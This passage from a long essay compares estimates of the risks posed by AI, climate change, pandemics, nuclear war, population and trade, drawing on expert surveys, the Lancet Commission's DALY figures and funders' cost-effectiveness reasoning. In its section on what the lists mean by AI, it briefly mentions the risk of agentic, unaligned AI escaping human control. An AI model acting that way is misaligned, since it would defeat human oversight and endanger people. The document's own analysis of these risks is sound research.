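| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.4% | – |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 3% | – |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% | – |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 272 experts on AI risk | A million deaths, 100 billion dollars or similar harm | Five years | Over 10% for each of 18 risks | – |
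| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 2% (slow progress) to 10% (rapid) | – |

In the AI column, 10% appears in five rows, with at least four different meanings. The climate column is nearly empty. Only Ord, and Pamlin and Armstrong, estimated both threats under one definition, and Pamlin and Armstrong's range for AI is too wide to rank it. In these sources, the numerical support for the claim that AI is likelier than climate change to end humanity therefore depends on Ord's judgement alone. Halstead's very low figure for climate change is consistent with this claim, but he made no matching estimate for AI.

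### How people arrive at the numbers

S. J. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods behind such figures in *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* (2020). They judged each method by its rigour, how it handles uncertainty, how easily researchers with little money can use it, and how useful it is for explaining risks and making policy. They found no method that was best for every purpose.

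Extrapolating from a historical record works well for asteroids but badly for AI, which has no such record. Breaking a catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities makes the reasoning easy to check, but it misses any route the analyst didn't think of. Large models, such as climate models, can represent physical processes in detail but usually leave out the wars and state failures that would determine whether anyone recovers.

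The remaining basis for an estimate is opinion. One person's estimate is easy to obtain and explain, but it may reflect that person's temperament as much as the evidence. A survey averages out individual quirks, but not a bias that most respondents share. Structured discussion can correct simple mistakes, but the tournament shows that it may not produce agreement. In a prediction market, nobody could collect the winnings from a correct bet on human extinction.

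Beard and colleagues are most critical of how people use the numbers. They found that researchers often repeat estimates from poorly executed studies even though better methods are available. Repetition can also make a guess look like a finding. Writers still cite the 19% estimate from the 2008 survey, although it was an informal poll, and such polls now also appear in the output of language models.

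### Thorstad's criticism of Ord

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of essays, *Exaggerating the Risks*, that Ord and others have published figures far higher than their evidence supports. On climate change, he objects that Ord examines the known ways heat could kill everybody, finds them implausible, and still arrives at 1 in 1,000. On engineered pandemics, he says Ord gives very little argument for a figure as high as 1 in 30. To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to reach isolated communities and kill nearly everyone it infected, and few people with the skill to make one would want that.

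Other estimates support Thorstad on pandemics. In the tournament, specialists put the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens at 1%, and superforecasters put it at 0.01%. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who study biological risks and consider extinction from a biological weapon possible but extremely unlikely. Ord's estimate is more than 300 times the superforecasters'. His definition is broader because it includes unrecoverable collapse, but that probably can't account for such a large difference.

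If Ord's 0.1% estimate for climate change is too high, climate change falls even further behind AI in the ranking. It would move up only if the AI figure were exaggerated by much more, which Thorstad also argues. He thinks the threats that are hardest to examine tend to get the highest estimates. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, makes a similar objection to forecasts of extinction from AI. She says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove.

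Ord can reply that poorly understood threats may be more dangerous because people cannot prepare for what they don't understand. That is a fair reason not to assume a probability of zero, but it does not support any particular number. No existing data could show whether his estimate of 10% is more accurate than an estimate of 1%.

### Why population and trade have no figures

None of these sources estimates the chance of extinction from overpopulation, or from trade and travel. The closest category is Pamlin and Armstrong's global collapse of the economy or society, for which they found no estimate to use. The empty rows don't mean the risk is zero. Forecasters need an event that either happens or doesn't by some date, such as a war, and a population of 10 billion is not that kind of event. If an epidemic arrived through air travel, most people would list it under pandemics.

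Forecasters could still estimate how much such conditions add to other risks. The institute's 2026 panel did something like this for the speed of AI progress. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, with AI accounting for about two thirds of that. With slow progress, the estimated chance of a catastrophe caused by AI was 2%, roughly 30% of the total, which suggests a total of about 7%. Rapid progress would then add about 8 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it mixes medians from different questions, and a world with rapid AI progress might also differ in other ways.

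The same method would work for the other worries. A panel could estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe if the world's population peaks at 9 billion and if it reaches 10.3 billion, or if air travel stays at its present level and if it falls by half.

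## Rankings by expected harm and by expert concern

Forecasts of extinction leave out most of what shortens people's lives. The medical journal *The Lancet* set up a 35-member commission to compare threats by lost health instead, and the commission published its results in October 2026. On its measure, governments could prevent more than twice as much harm by tackling obesity as by preventing the malicious use of AI.

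### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

The commission examined hundreds of possible threats and singled out 17. It concluded that two of them, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, could cause human extinction by 2100. El Espectador's *De la obesidad a una guerra nuclear* lists the other 15: air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, climate change, falling aid for health, conventional war, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, income inequality, low education, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing.

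The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes the arrangement as a pyramid with the two extinction threats at the top. The 15 threats that the commission expects to cause more than a billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) each between 2025 and 2100 come next, followed by a much longer list of lesser causes.

A DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Dying at 50 instead of 80 counts as about 30 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of a person's health counts as two. The COVID-19 pandemic caused about 500 million DALYs, so a threat has to cause roughly twice as many over 75 years to reach the second level.

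For each threat, the commission's researchers modelled a plausible good future and a plausible bad one in 204 countries and territories, and took the difference:

*avoidable DALYs = DALYs in the bad future − DALYs in the good future*

This resembles Ord's subtraction for risk factors, but it measures how much policy could change. A disease that killed just as many people in both futures would score zero. According to HealthStat's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία* (2026), a threat counted as catastrophic only if it could cause at least a billion DALYs, there was enough data to model it, and governments could do something about it. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of an interview with the commission's co-chair, adds that the commission left out meteors. It also left out "mirror life", hypothetical microbes made from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules,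 because it was too early to include them.

| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, in billions | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 | 19.5–26.9 |
| Low education | 16.1 | 12.2–22.8 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 | 6.5–28.8 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 | 0–15.6 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 | 0–24.5 |
| Poor mental health | 9.35 | 6.3–13.0 |
| Unhealthy ageing | 8.26 | 6.4–10.6 |
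| Climate change | 1.89 | – |

The first four central figures appear in Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja może unicestwić ludzkość*, and the ranges appear in *Dall’obesità alla guerra nucleare*, an article on the Italian political blog Il Blog di Beppe Grillo. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* puts AI and obesity at about the same level, which does not match these totals.

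The ranges overlap so much that the order is shaky. Nuclear conflict could come above obesity or at the very bottom.

Educated women tend to have fewer children, and El Espectador reports that part of the avoidable loss in the education figure comes from the resulting change in the size of the future population. Fewer births mean fewer people who can fall ill, and so fewer DALYs. By the same reasoning, extinction would count as a benefit because it would end all disease. The commission obviously doesn't intend this, but its method treats unborn people in nearly the opposite way to Bostrom, who counts their missing lives as most of the loss from extinction.

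### Where the AI figure comes from

Researchers can project deaths from smoking because they have decades of records. Pandemics are harder to project, though data from past ones help. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050*, an earlier forecasting paper, cites an estimate of a 2 to 3% annual chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19. If that held until 2100, the chance of at least one more would be 78 to 90%. No global AI disaster has happened, so for AI the commission relied on the judgement of experts and superforecasters.

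According to Il Blog di Beppe Grillo, the commission cites probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 of about 0.4% from a group of forecasters and 3% from AI specialists. Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?* reports the same two figures from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which is very likely the source. If so, a headline figure from October 2026 is based on estimates made just before ChatGPT came out.

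Newer forecasts might not have raised it, since the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel was no more worried about an AI catastrophe than the tournament's AI experts had been.

The commission's figure for AI depends heavily on whose estimate of extinction risk it used. As a rough calculation, if extinction deprived 9 billion people of an average of 50 healthy years each, the loss would be 450 billion DALYs. The specialists' 3% chance of extinction then gives an expected loss of 13.5 billion DALYs, and the superforecasters' 0.4% gives 1.8 billion. The published 10.4 billion corresponds to a chance of about 2.3%, which is much closer to the specialists' estimate. On the superforecasters' estimate alone, AI would be about level with climate change. Including AI disasters that kill many people but not everyone would raise both results somewhat.

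The nuclear figure also combines probability and impact. The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* (2026) reports that preventing nuclear conflict could avert an estimated 133 million deaths. This is an average over futures with and without a war, so if the chance of war were 4%, a war would have to kill about 3.3 billion people to produce it.

The losses come to about 70 healthy years per death, roughly twice the figure for COVID-19, which mostly killed older people. Famine kills many children, and the total may include illness among survivors.

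### The climate figure

The 1.89 billion DALYs for climate change are the difference in harm between 1.8°C and 4.4°C of warming. These temperatures match the IPCC's best estimates for the end of the century under a low-emissions scenario and its highest-emissions scenario, the successor to RCP8.5. Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C. If harm were proportional to warming, lowering that to 1.8°C would avert only about 0.7 billion DALYs, so more than half of the climate figure comes from using a 4.4°C scenario that now looks unlikely.

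However, the figure leaves a lot out. According to The Tribune, it covers causes such as extreme heat and air pollution, and the researchers said the true burden could be greater. Health losses would keep growing after 2100, and warming would intensify other threats, such as migration, in ways the figure does not yet reflect. So it is mostly an estimate of climate change as a direct cause of ill health, and it largely omits climate change as a risk factor for war or state failure, where Kemp and colleagues see the greatest danger.

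If each death meant the loss of 30 healthy years, the 2 billion deaths in the *Planetary Solvency* matrix would equal 60 billion DALYs, about 30 times the commission's figure for climate change and far more than its figure for obesity. The commission's climate figure is better supported for what it covers, but climate change could rank much higher in this table if someone found a sound way to count the indirect deaths.

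### Why the commission says it is not a ranking

An editorial in *The Lancet*, quoted by CNN, says the aim is to prompt action, not to rank threats. The commission has good reasons not to rank them. It thinks extinction threats deserve special attention even when their central estimates are lower than other threats', and that a threat with a small total may deserve priority because researchers have not yet quantified all the harm. Priorities also differ between countries. Obesity comes first in 154 of the 204 countries and territories, but low education does the most damage in sub-Saharan Africa.

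Nor can the totals be added up, because the threats overlap. Obesity raises blood pressure, for example, and poverty keeps children out of school.

Still, people tend to sort a list of comparable totals, and the pyramid is itself a ranking. It puts AI and nuclear war above everything else, while by DALYs they rank fourth and joint fifth among the eight threats in the table. The two orders differ because DALYs count extinction only as a very large number of deaths. A disaster that killed nine-tenths of humanity would cause about nine-tenths as many DALYs as one that killed everyone, so the difference between them that Parfit thought so important almost disappears. The pyramid restores that difference by putting extinction threats in a class of their own, which is a decision rather than the result of a calculation.

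### RAND's assessment

The American research organisation RAND avoided relying on a single measure. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring the government to assess global catastrophic risk, and the Department of Homeland Security asked RAND for help. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), by Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues, covers six hazards: asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI.

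They compare these hazards by likelihood, by the kind and scale of harm, by how the risk may change over the next decade, and by the quality of the evidence. Harm includes deaths, damage to ecosystems and social instability. They conclude that human activity is increasing the overall risk, while the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes stays much the same from decade to decade.

Keeping the criteria separate lets an official see that the asteroid estimate comes from counting objects in the sky and the AI estimate from argument, a difference that disappears once both are converted to DALYs. But the official still has to decide how to weigh a well-understood small risk against a poorly understood large one. The choice of six hazards also determines much of the result in advance, because population and trade could appear only as influences on something else.

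### Three surveys of concern

Opinion surveys are cheaper than models and cover more threats, but they measure how worried people are rather than the expected harm. Three well-known surveys used different questions and different groups of respondents.

| Survey | Who answers | What they judge | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, *Global Risks Report 2026* | More than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and other bodies | The severity of 33 risks over two and ten years | Two years: economic confrontation between countries. Ten years: extreme weather |
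| United Nations, *Global Risk Report* | More than 1,100 people in 136 countries | The likelihood and severity of 28 risks, and how ready the world is for them | Inaction on climate change |
| AXA, *Future Risks Report* (2026) | Typically about 3,500 risk specialists and 20,000 members of the public | The emerging risks that matter most to society over the next five to ten years | Specialists: AI and big data. Public: climate change |

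Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey ranked both AI and climate risks higher over ten years than over two. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" rose from 30th to fifth, and extreme weather rose from fourth to first.

A threat's rank also depends on how finely a survey divides it. The World Economic Forum lists extreme weather, loss of biodiversity and critical change to Earth systems separately, and they rank as the top three risks over ten years. Respondents rate each risk on its own, so splitting the environment into several entries gives it more places near the top. In AXA's survey, people choose only a few risks from a list, so splitting climate change would divide its votes and could move it out of first place.

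AXA, a French insurance company, asks specialists and the public similar questions, so comparing their answers is more informative than comparing results from different surveys. The specialists may differ from the public because they know more about AI or just because they encounter it more often at work. As recently as 2025, they also ranked climate change first. Climate change has not become less dangerous since then, so the shift in their ranking reflects growing alarm about AI more than reduced concern about the climate.

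None of these surveys includes a question about extinction. A respondent who expects AI to cause mass unemployment and one who expects it to kill everybody could give the same answer. The UN's wording differs because "inaction" refers to governments' failure to respond to a hazard. Someone could rate that failure very important without expecting civilisation to end.

### What the lists mean by AI

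The label matters more for AI than for any other threat. The Lancet Commission lists it as "malicious use", which suggests that someone must intend the harm. The commission's examples include AI-designed biological weapons and ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks. But Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes a passage that adds "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence", which is misalignment rather than misuse.

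Some of what the commission counts as an AI threat would appear under other headings in other lists. The commission lists natural pandemics but not engineered ones, so it covers engineered viruses mainly when AI helps design them. Ord lists engineered pandemics separately. The boundary between AI and nuclear war is just as unclear, because the commission counts AI's use of nuclear weapons among the ways a nuclear conflict could start.

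The Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report covers AI in military decision-making, a much narrower subject than AXA's "AI and big data". It would include a warning system that mistook a flock of birds for missiles, but not a chatbot that helped a terrorist. A specialist could choose AXA's category because of biased credit scores or leaked medical records.

Specialists in AI risk also disagree about what to fear most. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to name their three main concerns out of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Environmental harm was among the five risks that stayed high even with reasonable precautions, as was inequality and unemployment. On the Lancet's list, much of that harm would fall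 under climate change or income inequality.

A list that ranks AI first and another that ranks it fourth may be ranking different risks. AXA doesn't report how many experts fear a loss of control over AI, and the Lancet Commission reports this only in part.

### How population dropped off the lists

In 2020 the Commission for the Human Future, an Australian group, included population growth beyond what the Earth can support in its list of ten catastrophic risks. The Global Challenges Foundation still named population growth in 2022, but population growth is missing from the foundation's 2026 report and from the Lancet's list of 17 threats.

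Pamlin and Armstrong had already left population out of the twelve risks they described for the same foundation in 2015, so it has not dropped out of these lists as steadily as this suggests. Whether it appears seems to depend on who draws up the list as well as on the evidence. People who start from the planet's limits tend to include it, while those who look for events that could kill a large part of humanity tend to leave it out.

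The Lancet Commission is very unlikely to have overlooked population, since its co-chair, Natalia Kanem, used to run the UN Population Fund. When IHME (2022), the health research institute that did the modelling, announced the commission, it listed "demographic changes and inverted population pyramids" among the threats to examine. An inverted pyramid is a society with more old people than young ones, so by then the worry was about too few births. Only unhealthy ageing remains from that concern in the final list of 17.

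The commission's model still includes population growth, which affects other threats. In the main projection, the world's population peaks at about 9.5 billion in 2064, lower and earlier than the UN expects. But sub-Saharan Africa's share of that population rises from 15.3% to about 36.7% by 2100. Il Blog di Beppe Grillo reports that population there may grow faster than the economy, which would keep more people in extreme poverty. That adds to the totals for low education, inequality and probably childhood malnutrition. The old fear that the whole world would run out of food has become a more specific concern about growth in places that are already poor.

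The commission does not publish an estimate of how many DALYs another billion people would add, so population's absence from the 17 does not show that it matters less than, say, alcohol.

### Where trade and travel are hidden

The Lancet's list does not include trade and travel as a separate threat, though several of the threats it does include depend on them. Natural pandemics and drug-resistant bacteria spread with travellers. Falling health aid disrupts the network that carries money and medicine to poor countries.

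Nuclear famine is the clearest case. According to the passage of the commission's report quoted by Common Dreams, a famine after a nuclear war would reach every region through "reduced caloric availability and cascading food-system failures". Sub-Saharan Africa has no nuclear weapons, yet it accounts for 2.97 of the 9.35 billion DALYs, almost a third. Some of that loss would come from failed local harvests and some from imports that never arrived. The published totals count all of it under nuclear conflict, so they cannot show how much of it a more resilient food trade would prevent.

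The World Economic Forum's list comes closer to naming trade as a risk, but respondents mostly fear that trade will break down. They ranked "geoeconomic confrontation", in which countries use tariffs, sanctions and control of supplies as weapons, first over two years. They rated disrupted supply chains and infectious diseases separately. A country that permanently closed its borders might lower its risk from infectious diseases but add to the other two risks, and the survey has no entry that combines these effects.

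## From ranking risks to setting priorities

The largest risk is not always the best place to spend the next dollar. Cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets roughly 100 times as much research money, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*. An extra million dollars might therefore save more lives if it went to tuberculosis. Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, uses comparisons like this to decide what to support.

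### What an extra dollar achieves

The usual method has three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem people would solve by increasing the resources for it by a given percentage. Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one extra dollar would be. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by an organisation that gives careers advice, multiplies them:

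*good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)*

The percentages cancel, so the equation is true by definition. To use it, people also need to assume something about diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours assumes that each doubling of spending solves about the same share of a problem, because people take the best opportunities first. If *V* is the problem's importance, *s* the share that a doubling would solve and *R* current spending, an extra dollar is worth about:

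*V × s ÷ (0.69 × R)*

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, progress is roughly ten times harder on a problem that already gets ten times the resources of an otherwise similar one.

This can fail in a very new field, where a second researcher may make the first more productive. A problem can also be neglected for a good reason. Ageing causes almost two thirds of ill health and few institutes work on preventing it, but many scientists think prevention is extremely hard.

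### Climate and AI compared

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts all climate finance at about $1.6 trillion a year, of which philanthropy supplied $6–10 billion as of 2024. The figures for AI safety cover only one funder. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects more than $1 billion in 2026. Companies, governments and other donors also fund AI safety, so the total is higher.

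Suppose doubling the spending on either problem would solve the same share of it, and climate philanthropy stays at $8 billion. The table shows how many times as much good an extra dollar would do if spent on AI safety rather than climate.

| Measure of importance | AI safety at $168 million (2024), climate philanthropy | AI safety at $1 billion (2026), climate philanthropy | AI safety at $1 billion, all climate finance |
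|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally important | 48 | 8 | 1,600 |
| The Lancet Commission's avoidable DALYs | 260 | 44 | 8,800 |
| Ord's risks, plus an invented 0.8 points of indirect climate risk | 530 | 89 | 18,000 |
| Ord's direct risks | 4,800 | 800 | 160,000 |

The result in the top row comes entirely from the spending gap. AI's advantage fell to a sixth of its earlier size in two years because one funder gave more, regardless of any change in the danger. The definition of climate spending has an even larger effect, changing the result 200-fold.

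The last column is the hardest to defend. Investors put much of the $1.6 trillion into things like solar farms and expect to earn it back, while an extra charitable dollar would more likely go to research or lobbying. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort on a problem and accounts for everything else in its estimate of tractability. Comparing one AI funder with all climate philanthropy also favors AI. If everyone else spent another $3 billion on AI safety, the 2026 figures would fall to a quarter of their value.

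Priorities for allocating money and people can also differ. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. An extra researcher may therefore be worth much more than their salary.

### Reversing the order

Climate change ranks above AI safety if it is more tractable by a factor larger than the number in the table. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the resources might remove 10 to 100% of the harm from an easy problem and about 1% from a slow one. If the figure is 10% for climate change and 1% for AI, the ranking reverses in the top row for 2026 but not in the other three.

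Doubling the resources for AI safety might also solve much less than 1% of the problem. 80,000 Hours gives its lowest tractability score to problems where a doubling solves only 0.01%. If AI gets that score and climate stays at 10%, climate ranks above AI in every row for 2026, even with Ord's direct risks. This assumption is pessimistic about AI safety research, but it can't be ruled out because nobody has measured how much the research lowers the risk.

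Giving less weight to future people also raises climate change's priority relative to AI. Ord's figures concern the loss of humanity's whole future, while the Lancet Commission counts only healthy years lost (DALYs) by 2100. Using the commission's DALYs instead of Ord's direct risks cuts AI's advantage from a factor of 800 to 44. With the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction from AI, the two threats cause roughly equal expected harm by 2100 (top row). Climate change then needs to be only about eight times as tractable as AI risk to match its priority.

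Readers can easily miss how much weight a scoring table gives to future people. 80,000 Hours' table treats cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points as equal to saving 100 million years of healthy life every year. If the 8.2 billion people now alive have an average of 40 healthy years left, that cut saves them about 330 million years in total. A programme that saved 100 million years annually would pass that total in its fourth year, so most of the value assigned to preventing extinction must come from people not yet born. 80,000 Hours calls these exchange rates extremely uncertain and says they are partly out of date.

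Even if AI had a large advantage, other risks should still get some of the money. With this kind of diminishing returns, a fixed budget is best split in proportion to *V × s*. If we use the commission's DALYs and assume equal tractability, a $9 billion budget would split into about $7.6 billion for AI and $1.4 billion for climate. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes the same principle for health and poverty grants, where a funder keeps moving money until the next dollar would do equal good in every area.

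### What advisers and funders conclude

In March 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 13 pressing problems, with loss of control over AI first and climate change last. AI-enabled seizures of power came second; 80,000 Hours had added that problem in *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). Although climate change came last, it still ranked above hundreds of problems that were not on the list.

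80,000 Hours ranks climate change low partly because it already receives funding and partly because 80,000 Hours finds nothing in the IPCC's reports to suggest that warming will destroy civilisation. It argues that a 30% loss of output would still leave people in 75 years about four times richer than now, if the economy kept growing by 2.5% a year. The arithmetic is right, but people who fear a climate collapse expect that growth to stop. 80,000 Hours no longer investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, so its view of climate change rests mainly on past research.

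It does identify the assumptions that affect its ranking. Factory farming and global health would rise without its concern for future generations, its focus on catastrophes, its expectations about AI and its willingness to back uncertain projects. Without concern for animals as well, global health might come first. Climate change does not come first in any of the alternatives it describes.

Coefficient Giving now puts more weight on importance and less on tractability, which it found hard to judge in advance. That shift favours AI, where the stakes may be enormous but nobody knows how much the work helps. But the organisation deliberately divides its money between different moral outlooks, and also funds global health and farm animal welfare. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) says that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, so AI safety received about a third.

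Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, the funder filed its brief investigation of climate, *Anthropogenic Climate Change*, under global health and wellbeing. Its global catastrophic risks heading covered biosecurity, AI, forecasting and building up the field. It made one grant under that heading, of $5,250, for research into how climate change might affect risks such as nuclear war, recorded in *Ann Garth Climate Change Research*. Its largest AI safety grant, in 2026, was $160 million, though a single climate grant can't show how much the funder cared about indirect climate risk.

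Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, applies the same three factors within climate. According to its *Climate Fund*, the fund granted $40 million in 2025 and plans for worst-case scenarios. In Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years*, the fund's manager describes the approach as "going where others aren't going for the wrong reasons". This approach includes advanced geothermal and nuclear power, and political support for climate policy among American conservatives.

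Founders Pledge's *Support High-Impact Climate Solutions* argues that modest spending on advocacy can influence billions in public research money. Suppose $1 million of lobbying has a 1% chance of moving $1 billion into useful research. The expected gain is $10 million, ten times the cost. A tenfold gain in tractability is enough to reverse the top row of the table for 2026, so a well-chosen climate project could compete with an average AI project even though climate as a whole looks crowded. 80,000 Hours similarly says of its own method that a carefully chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to score better than a broad one, such as global health.

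Population has no entry on 80,000 Hours' main list, under Open Philanthropy's old heading for catastrophic risks, or among the paths to impact that Founders Pledge sets out for its climate fund. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that birth rates change the number of people too slowly for an extra dollar to prevent much of this century's risk. General resilience, such as the ability to feed people after harvests fail, also lacks its own entry on those lists, which is harder to explain.

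### Where research attention goes

In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues measured attention to each risk by counting papers. In July 2024 they searched a large open database for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. They grouped documents that cite the same works, discarded irrelevant groups and were left with ten clusters. AI had the most papers, closely followed by climate change. Pandemics and food security also had their own clusters, but population and trade did not.

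The near-tie exists despite the gap in spending because the search finds only work that uses the field's own terms. Most climate science never mentions existential risk, so the count is a poor measure of how many people study the climate. It does suggest that researchers who think about the worst outcomes have not ignored climate change.

The field grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. The cluster on food security and resilience only began in 2015. Most of the research comes from the United States and Britain, and a small group of authors wrote many of the papers. Jehn works for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes research on resilient food, so he has an interest in some of the research he counted. But the search and the code are public, so anyone can repeat the count.

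### One vision of the future

A small group of authors may also share a set of values. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field since Bostrom's early papers. They say it combines the beliefs that people should explore ways of becoming more than human, that the best future contains the most total wellbeing, and that effects on the distant future usually matter most.

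Cremer and Kemp object first to the definitions. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. His definition would put a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They think few people would agree. They want researchers to study how extinction could happen separately from the question of which futures are good.

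This is a strong objection to Bostrom's definition, but it may not change the ranking much, because few if any of the published estimates for AI or climate seem to depend on counting peaceful stagnation as a catastrophe. A defender can also reply that an unpopular moral view may be correct. Cremer and Kemp accept that being unrepresentative does not make a view wrong, but they worry that relying on one such view is risky when philosophers disagree.

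Their criticism of methods has more effect on the ranking. They say the field lists separate threats and multiplies guessed probabilities by enormous values, while disaster researchers also look at vulnerability and exposure. Better methods would probably rank climate change and trade higher, since their effects are mostly indirect. 80,000 Hours reasonably argues that people who refuse to compare problems still choose between them, only with less thought, but this doesn't justify any particular set of guesses.

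The third complaint is that the field is narrow, with its main centres in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and much of its money coming from a few very rich donors. The original paper, Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021), calculates that Open Philanthropy had by then given $196 million for AI risks, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for global catastrophic risks in general. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent* quotes a policy of surveying domain experts and general advisers "who share our values". It is sensible to judge importance on the basis of shared values, but people who share values often share factual assumptions too.

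Cremer and Kemp's remedy is to let citizens deliberate about which risks to take. This could change priorities a lot if the public weighs the risks differently from specialists. Citizens might also change their minds after hearing the evidence, which deliberation is meant to allow.

### People harmed now

Other critics complain that talk of extinction distracts from harm that is already happening. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this objection to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They said the letter ignored exploited workers, the mass use of other people's data, fake media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

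One reply is that extinction would kill people who are alive today. At the present population, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 82 million lives. 80,000 Hours says that AI and biological risks would plausibly stay at the top of its list even if it cared only about people alive now, provided transformative AI arrived as soon as 2030. This reply depends on accepting the probability, so it won't persuade someone who thinks 1% is a hundred times too high.

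Funders can also pay for both. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) announces a Coefficient Giving programme of $10–30 million on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The upper figure is about 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, so the critics could reasonably ask for more.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

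Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the critics' claim in 2025, in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about catastrophic risks from AI made participants more worried about them, but did not make them less worried about present harms like bias and misinformation. A few minutes of reading is a poor model of years of news coverage, and the experiments did not test whether worry about AI reduces support for climate action.

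The COVID-19 pandemic is a closer parallel for climate. Matthew Sisco and colleagues reported in 2023 that the pandemic drew attention away from climate change, but people did not become less worried about it. Jehn and colleagues found a similar shift among researchers. In 2020 the number of papers fell or stayed level in every cluster except pandemics, where it rose. Attention is evidently limited in the short run, but a sudden emergency that closed schools and laboratories is not much like a slowly growing concern about AI.

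Funding shows little sign of the same effect. If all of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for AI safety had come out of climate finance, total climate finance would have fallen by about 0.06%. Taking it all from climate philanthropy would be a serious loss, of about an eighth, but Coefficient Giving was never a large climate donor. It says it is also increasing its grants for biosecurity, global health and farm animals. Conflict is more likely over scarcer resources, such as a minister's time or a talented graduate's career.

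### Measures that reduce several risks

Some measures reduce several risks at once, so there is less need to choose between those risks. Resilient food supplies, such as grain stores and foods that need little sunlight to produce, would help after a nuclear war, a super-eruption, an asteroid impact or a severe climate shock. Ord's estimates of the direct existential risk from these four add up to about 0.21%. If better preparation removed a tenth of that, it would reduce existential risk by 0.021 percentage points. An AI project could match this by removing about 0.2% of the risk from AI, which Ord puts at 10%. If the risk from AI is instead 0.4%, as the superforecasters estimated, the project would have to remove about 5% of it.

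Keeping peace between the great powers would address a larger share of the total risk. Ord attributes about 1.7 percentage points of risk to great-power war, so removing a tenth of that would be worth eight times as much as the food programme. But its tractability is unclear, since nobody knows what it would cost to make such a war 10% less likely or less harmful.

Protection against pandemics may offer the best combination of breadth and size. 80,000 Hours recommends regularly sequencing the genetic material in waste water, storing protective equipment and sterilising indoor air with ultraviolet light. These measures work in much the same way whether a virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist with an AI assistant. On Ord's figures, removing a tenth of the risk from engineered pandemics would reduce existential risk by about 0.33 percentage points, 16 times as much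 as the food programme.

Adapting work that is already under way can be cheaper still. *Promoting climate considerations* argues that building climate into existing programmes can improve them and reduce the effects of warming. For example, a malaria charity could plan for the districts that mosquitoes will reach as the climate warms.

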